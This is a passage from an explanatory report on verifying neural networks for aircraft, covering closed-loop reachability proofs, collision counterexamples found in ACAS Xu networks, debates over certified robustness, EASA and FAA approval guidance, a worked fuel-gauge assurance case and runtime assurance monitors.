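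The proofs described so far are mostly *open-loop*, meaning that they consider the network alone, for one decision at a time. *Closed-loop* verification adds a model of how the aircraft moves. If xₜ is the situation at step t and f(xₜ) is the network's command, the model g gives the next situation:

xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, f(xₜ))

*Reachability analysis* applies this to sets. It starts with the set X₀ of all permitted starting situations and computes a set X₁ that contains every situation possible one step later, then X₂, and so on. If none of the sets up to X_T contains a collision, the system is safe for T steps.

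For example, suppose a network steers a taxiing aircraft, and a verifier has shown that each command removes between 40 and 60 per cent of the distance d to the centreline. Wind can push the aircraft by up to 0.5 metres per step. Then

|dₜ₊₁| ≤ 0.6·|dₜ| + 0.5

An aircraft that starts within 3 metres of the centreline is within 2.3 metres after one step and within 1.88 metres after two. Every aircraft in the starting set is still in that set after one step, so none can ever leave it. A set with this property is called an *invariant*, and it extends a proof about one step to unlimited time.

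Most real systems are harder to analyse. The computed sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess grows with each step, much as interval bounds widen with each layer. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this excess by applying linear relaxation to the network and the motion together over several steps. They tested their tool on 12 standard problems with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. It proved the requirement for six of the eight problems where the requirement holds, taking between half a second and 14 minutes. No tool in the comparison solved the other two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre.

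### A collision that open-loop proofs missed

ACAS Xu shows how much the closed loop can matter. The Reluplex study had proved that the networks it checked never advise "clear of conflict" for certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the complete set of 45 networks prevents collisions. They searched backwards:

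1. They divided all collision situations, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, into 1,267,200 small sets.
2. For each set, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier situations to a grid, ran the networks on them, and kept the ones where the advisory led towards the collision.
4. They repeated this until no earlier situations remained, which proves the set unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive. In that case they had found a complete path to a collision.

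The search usually found a path to a collision in under a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the paths without rounding, the original networks also steered the aircraft into collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's track when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

In another case, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These two numbers describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. A robustness proof for a bearing of −179.9 ± 1 degrees would normally not cover the problem, because that interval doesn't include +179.9.

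Many failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran proved that no collision was possible when the aircraft using the system flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It checks for collisions only once a second and assumes perfect sensors, an immediate response to each advisory and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions make the proof less useful, although they make the counterexamples more convincing, because the system fails even under ideal conditions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved similar networks safe for bounded aircraft motion, and found that unsafe encounters were possible under looser bounds.

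Teuber and colleagues used a different method to obtain proofs that hold for unlimited time. They started from rules defining which vertical manoeuvres are acceptable in each situation. Other researchers had already proved that an aircraft that always follows these rules avoids collisions, so the verifier only had to show that the network's advisories obey the rules, which is an open-loop question.

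They applied this to eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, one for each previous advisory, with intruders in level flight. The analysis left out "clear of conflict" advisories. For the remaining advisories, two networks were safe in every such encounter. The other six were unsafe, and each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network reversed an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft collided six seconds later. A less complete search with climbing or descending intruders found failures in the two "safe" networks as well.

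### Inputs outside the domain

A robustness proof doesn't limit the network's output outside the region the proof covers, but the network still produces an output there. Far from its training data, a ReLU network extrapolates linearly. If a bearing-life estimate falls by 100 hours for each unit of vibration at the edge of the operational design domain, it may keep falling at that rate beyond the edge until it is negative.

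The boundary of the system's operating range can also be in the wrong place. In one collision that Bak and Tran describe, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within 60,760 feet, but the aircraft was too slow to avoid it. They suggest extending the range, which would probably require retraining. No proof about the advisories inside the original range could have corrected this problem.

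*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) proposes a monitor that checks in flight whether inputs match the training conditions. But a simple check of the parameters listed in the operational design domain (ODD) can't detect a new condition, such as snow, that the ODD doesn't mention.

### Does certified robustness protect against attack?

Security researchers call a proof of local robustness *certified robustness*, but the term doesn't imply certification by an authority. Cullen and colleagues argue that such proofs do not yet make a model secure and may give users a false sense of security. A certificate alone can't show whether an attacker has already altered the input. If one has, the certified radius may describe how stable the wrong answer is.

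Cullen and colleagues also point out that attackers don't have to measure a change the way the certificate does. As the earlier calculations for small photographs showed, a Euclidean certificate covers only a tiny change to each pixel when every pixel changes at once, so it may not cover faint noise across the whole image. Published radii can also help attackers by ruling out changes that are too small to work, so the researchers recommend showing them only to trusted users.

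Two years earlier, Mangal and colleagues had argued for certification because defences that rely on testing tend to fail when someone invents a better attack, while no new attack can break a proof within its stated limits. A component that calculates a certified radius for each input can also reject inputs whose radius is too small. If an attacker can change an input by at most 0.2 and the received input has a certified radius of 0.3, the original input must have led to the same decision, although that decision may have been wrong even without the attack.

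Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for an attacker who is known to stay within the limit. They also agree in principle with the objection that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to lead users, especially those who don't understand the technical conditions, to neglect other defences.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether real attackers stay within the limit. An engineer can derive a limit on sensor noise from measurements, but someone who transmits false position reports can shift an intruder's reported position by miles. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that real attackers don't face such limits. The developer of a safety-related component would have to justify the limit with other security measures, such as checks on where each message came from.

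### Two readings of the gaps

A sceptic could conclude from these gaps that proofs play only a marginal part in approval. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the classical principle that developers need a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves. On this view, that is infeasible for machine learning, and proving robustness within a few thousand boxes of inputs hardly changes that. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that assurance should aim at the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". A developer who follows this advice would put most of the effort into the surrounding system.

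Proofs can, however, exclude failures that sampling is unlikely to find. Bak and Tran compared their search with 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations each. For encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically, the simulations produced an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches had none. A developer who ran one batch would probably have reported no collisions for an unsafe system. Similarly, Teuber and colleagues studied a network that steered an airship and performed very well on average. They used a verifier to show that unlikely gusts of wind made it unsafe in large parts of the input space.

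Mangal and colleagues also describe an indirect benefit of robustness for perception networks. They cite studies in which more accurate perception led to stronger safety guarantees for the whole system, and in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate at the points where they were robust. The link between robustness and accuracy is a correlation, so a developer would still have to show that it holds for a particular system.

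The choice between these readings depends largely on the component. If a network has few inputs, a written requirement and a good model of the aircraft's motion, a proof can rule out collisions throughout whole encounters, under stated assumptions. The sceptical reading is more convincing for a camera network, because the available proofs cover small changes to individual photographs and nobody can write down everything the network should recognise.

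## How do these results count towards approval?

Aviation authorities don't currently require mathematical proofs about neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence of stability, robustness and explainability, and mostly lets the applicant choose the method. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees with each applicant on what evidence to provide. A proof therefore counts only as one part of a wider safety argument. Both authorities are starting with functions whose failure would have limited consequences.

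### What the European texts ask for

EASA's current guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper, isn't law, but EASA applies its objectives to individual projects through *special conditions*, which are extra requirements for features that the existing rules don't cover. Three other texts are in preparation. The table draws on EASA's announcements, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), and *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the web page of the EUROCAE group writing the industry standard.

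| Text | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | AI that assists people or works with them | Published March 2024 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | General rules on AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Comments closed March 2026; responses still awaited in September |
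| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for trained components up to Level C | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |

According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's Issue 02 requires stable and robust behaviour across the entire operational design domain (ODD), including edge and corner cases. Proofs can cover a whole ODD only for networks with a few inputs, so applicants with other networks have to combine proofs with statistical evidence. EASA also expects applicants to show that conversion to the inference model doesn't degrade the network's behaviour.

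Formal methods have no settled status in EASA's scheme. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list formal methods, runtime monitors and automated test generation as methods that EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance. An *acceptable means of compliance* is a method that EASA has published as one way to meet a rule. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. A developer can cite the ForMuLA project as a good precedent, but still has to persuade EASA to accept each use of a proof.

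EASA's explainability requirement is also somewhat flexible. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects additional safety measures if a model's logic can't be fully understood. Weak explanations therefore don't necessarily rule out approval, but they increase the demands on the surrounding system.

NPA 2025-07 would turn parts of this guidance into rules, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal is needed to apply its general requirements to particular kinds of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that requirements will depend on how much authority the AI has and how its failure would affect safety. In September 2026, EASA (2026) summarised its approach for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities and suggested they ask how an applicant has verified generalisation and robustness, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.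 The summary mentions robustness testing but not formal methods, though it is only a short overview. It is consistent with a framework that specifies properties and leaves the methods open.

Proposed Issue 03 matters for networks like Boeing's collision avoidance planner, which was trained with reinforcement learning, because Issue 02 concentrates on supervised learning. EASA (2026) says the new issue also addresses systems whose human user is remote or absent during operation. A developer of such a system can't rely on a pilot to notice a wrong output, so approval depends more on the evidence about the network and its monitors.

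### The draft industry standard

ED-324/ARP6983 could become the counterpart of DO-178C for trained components. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE, its US counterpart, are writing it, and both authorities take part. Under Cofer's 2023 outline of the process, the developer has to show that the trained model has no unintended behaviour, with evidence on generalisation, stability and robustness, and then that the implementation preserves the model's properties. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the developer has to show this last point in the surrounding system or software, because tests of a single item can't establish it.

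SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft from August 2025. The draft covers only supervised models that stay fixed after training, and developers can't use the standard for components that the safety assessment assigns to Level A or B. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the target date has since moved from June to December 2026. Supporting reports on example applications and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027, so early users will have to work without them.

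### The FAA's position and other sectors

The FAA is using individual applications to develop general rules. Its 2024 roadmap favours trained models that don't change in service and proposes starting with low-criticality functions or with settings such as experimental and cargo aircraft. For each new function, the applicant and the FAA settle the open questions in an *issue paper*, a document that records how the applicant will show compliance.

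In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that each applicant should turn into requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and data completeness. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes, so a local robustness proof or a Lipschitz bound addresses it directly. Expected error and level of confidence need statistical evidence.

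The FAA uses "unintended behaviour" for a model's output when the input lies outside the ODD. Cofer uses the term for behaviour that contradicts the intended function, which can also occur inside the ODD. Under the FAA's definition, a proof that covers the entire ODD provides no evidence about unintended behaviour. To address it, the developer would need a monitor that detects inputs outside the ODD or a proof about the system's response to them.

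The FAA is also concerned that ED-324 emphasizes the development process too much and the deployed model too little. Proofs might help here because they are evidence about a particular model rather than about how it was developed. But the FAA is interested in what runs on the aircraft, so a proof that ignores rounding or conversion would only partly address the concern.

Outside aviation, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) gives developers in any industry a common way to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, but an assessor still has to decide how much robustness a particular product needs. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses AI safety in road vehicles and builds on the car industry's existing safety standards. Its central requirement is a structured safety argument, and a proof can be one piece of evidence in that argument.

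### An assurance case for a fuel gauge

An assurance case divides its main claim about the system into smaller claims and links each to evidence and assumptions. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report intended to inform the FAA, defines evidence as a product of development together with a verifiable statement about it. For example, a file of a million "unsat" results becomes evidence only when the developer states which property they establish, for which network and over which inputs.

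Fuel measurement is one of Cofer's examples of aviation applications. Suppose a tank holds 2,000 kilograms of fuel. One probe measures the fuel's depth, and two other sensors measure the aircraft's pitch and roll. A network with these three inputs replaces a slow geometric calculation of the quantity. Too high a reading is more dangerous than too low, because the crew could run out of fuel. The safety requirement is therefore that the gauge never overstates the quantity by more than 50 kilograms.

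The developer can prove most of this requirement as follows:

1. They divide each input range into 100 parts, which gives a million boxes.
2. For each box B, a verifier calculates an upper limit u(B) on the network's output.
3. The geometric model gives v(B), the smallest true quantity that could produce a sensor reading in B, allowing for sensor error.
4. The box passes if u(B) − v(B) ≤ 49 kilograms. The remaining kilogram is an allowance for rounding in the aircraft's computer.

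If the true quantities that could produce a reading in one box differ by up to 30 kilograms, that leaves 19 kilograms for the network's error and the looseness of the verifier's bounds. The developer can split any box that fails into smaller ones. At a tenth of a second per box, the million proofs take about 28 hours on one processor. The proofs establish more than local robustness because they compare the output with the right answer and cover every combination of readings within the stated ranges.

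The full case also needs other claims:

| Claim | Support | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The crew can tolerate an overstatement of 50 kg | System safety assessment | Another system may use the reading in a way the assessment missed |
| The input ranges cover normal flight | Flight recordings | Unlisted conditions, such as fuel sloshing in turbulence |
| The tank matches the geometric model | Tests with weighed fuel at different angles | Tanks vary between aircraft and bend under load |
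| The trained model never overstates by more than 49 kg | A million proofs | A fault in the verifier, unless a separate program checks its certificates |
| The running software stays within 1 kg of the trained model | Rounding bound and tests on the aircraft's computer | The processor or compiler may not follow the assumed arithmetic |
| At fixed pitch and roll, more depth never lowers the reading | Monotonicity proof | The reading could still rise by the wrong amount |
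| Engineers can explain an odd reading | Recorded inputs, repeat runs and feature scores | The scores depend on the chosen baseline and carry no guarantee |
| The crew learn of faults the proofs don't cover | Monitor that compares the reading with fuel flow | The monitor may share a fault with the gauge |

The explanation contributes least here because the network has only three inputs, so an engineer can plot its output directly and may not need feature scores. For a camera network, explanations would help more in finding defects, but the claim that the output is correct would rest mainly on tests.

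Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for weak evidence for another if the conclusion needs both. If an assessor is 99.99 per cent sure of the proofs but only 95 per cent sure that the tank matches the geometric model, the argument supports at most 95 per cent confidence that the requirement is met. Further proofs about the network would not raise this limit, but more tests with weighed fuel might.

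How strong the whole case has to be is still unsettled. Agogino and colleagues list evidence from every stage of development, including formal specification and analysis, but don't say how much is enough at each level of criticality. An applicant can use their list to look for missing evidence, but has to agree with the authority on when the case is complete.

### Runtime assurance

The last claim in the table relies on a monitor that runs during operation. The aircraft can subtract the fuel its engines have burned from the quantity at take-off and compare the result with the network's reading. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the system warns the crew and shows the lower figure, because the comparison alone doesn't show which one is wrong. After a leak, for example, the network's reading should fall with the true quantity, while the calculated figure stays too high.

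*Runtime assurance* generalises this idea. A simpler, trusted monitor checks the output of a complex component and switches to a backup when the output isn't safe. In the Collins demonstration described earlier, the monitor selected between a neural network's and a backup program's plans for avoiding an intruder. According to Cofer, the test aircraft received the intruder's position through ADS-B, the radio system aircraft use to broadcast their position, and carried out the selected plan automatically.

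The scenarios included the defective network, different encounter geometries and a moving area of bad weather. In another scenario, the system replanned to extend the period the monitor could assess. Cofer gives no counts of encounters, correct switches or false alarms, so the demonstration shows how the arrangement works on an aircraft but not how reliable it is.

A small calculation shows where the burden of proof moves. Let p be the share of encounters in which the network's plan is unsafe, m the share of those plans that the monitor misses, a the share of safe plans that it wrongly rejects, and b the share of switches after which the backup fails. The overall share of unsafe encounters is then

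p·m + p·(1 − m)·b + (1 − p)·a·b

Suppose the network acts unsafely in 1 in 1,000 encounters, the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors, and the backup fails 1 in 1,000 times that it takes over. Suppose also that the monitor raises a false alarm in 1 in 100 of the encounters the network would handle safely. The network alone would cause 1,000 unsafe encounters per million, but the whole system causes only about 12. About ten of these happen when a false alarm hands control to the backup and the backup fails. Making the network ten times as reliable reduces the total only to about 10, while halving the false alarms reduces it to about 7. The safety argument therefore depends far more on the monitor and the backup than on the network.

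This is useful if the monitor and backup are conventional programs, because the developer can then qualify them under DO-178C at the level the hazard requires. Their reliability still needs evidence. Under the 3/n rule, supporting a claim that the monitor misses at most one unsafe plan in 1,000 requires testing it on about 3,000 independent unsafe plans without a miss. A good network rarely produces that many, so a practical way to generate them is to use a deliberately defective network. However, deliberate defects may be easier to detect than those that arise in training.

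The monitor also has to act early enough. If two aircraft approach each other at a combined 400 feet per second and the backup needs 20 seconds to create a safe distance, the monitor has to reject a bad plan while the aircraft are still at least 8,000 feet apart. The network, the backup and the monitor may also depend on the same data, so if the intruder broadcasts a wrong position, all three can accept a path that leads to a collision.

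Some functions have no simple check of this kind. A monitor can calculate whether a planned path is too close to another aircraft, but deciding whether a camera network has missed a person on the runway is as hard as the original task. The monitor would need another sensor or a second network with its own evidence.

Runtime assurance doesn't automatically reduce what EASA requires of the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a trained component is not assigned a lower assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system, and that it must meet the full requirements of its assigned level. A developer who wants to put a lightly tested network behind a strong monitor therefore has to agree on the network's level with the authority first.

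### Where to start, and doubts about high criticality

Cofer proposes starting with low-criticality functions and very simple networks. For Level D software, he suggests that the developer might supplement the usual requirements-based tests with a description of the ODD, the training and verification data, and the basic architecture. The fuel gauge network has three bounded inputs and a reference calculation, so it would count as simple, and he would allow simple networks even at Level A after full learning assurance.

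EASA and the draft standard accept only part of this proposal. Neither offers a way to approve trained components at Level A or B, however simple they are. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's limit to a lack of operating experience and accepted assurance techniques. They also report that the committee behind the draft standard has not agreed on guidance for these levels.

Testing is another reason to set the limit at Level C. Authorities usually allow a major failure, the worst kind that Level C software may contribute to, about once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet could provide evidence for that rate with 300,000 failure-free hours, but would need three billion for a catastrophic failure. These rates apply to whole systems, and DO-178C doesn't assign failure rates to software. Still, service experience can provide meaningful evidence at Level C, while a case at Level A has to rest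 almost entirely on analysis and design.

Several researchers doubt that analysis of the model can provide enough evidence for approval. Christensen and colleagues argue that formal methods give strong guarantees for selected properties, but that nobody has yet used them to show agreement with a complete policy across a full grid of inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby object, as described earlier, that developers don't understand a trained network well enough for a critical role. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that SMT-based verification needs full access to a model's architecture and weights, and proposes a statistical framework for certification. An aircraft manufacturer can often demand that access by contract, but may not get it from a supplier that treats the weights as a trade secret.

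Statistical certification does not require access, but it is weakest at the highest levels, where the tests would take far too long. The objections to proof are also much weaker for the fuel gauge, because the proofs compare the network with a complete reference over every permitted input, and most of the remaining doubts, such as those about the tank, the sensors and the processor, would also apply to a conventional program. The main obstacle for the gauge at Level A is therefore the lack of an agreed procedure. A runway detector has no such reference, so it would still lack evidence even if a procedure were agreed.

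### What authorities have accepted so far

The clearest precedent is Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins function that suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function as a low-risk trial, since it is Level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

Collins submitted a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say this shows that existing processes can certify new machine learning functions. However, the FAA approved only a way to show compliance, and a product that uses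 the function still has to meet it. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention neither robustness proofs nor feature scores when they describe the submission, so the precedent gives little guidance on how the FAA would treat either.

A more demanding application is PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that warns pilots of nearby traffic. It supplements existing traffic-avoidance equipment and can detect birds, gliders and parachutes. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported in June that Daedalean was seeking Level C approval from the FAA and EASA, which had completed two of four planned audits. AIN gave the end of 2025 as the expected approval date.

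In October 2025, AOPA, the US pilots' association, said PilotEye was still undergoing certification. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, as saying that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026 and that its safety would be assessed continuously once it was in service. There appears to be no public announcement that either authority has certified PilotEye.
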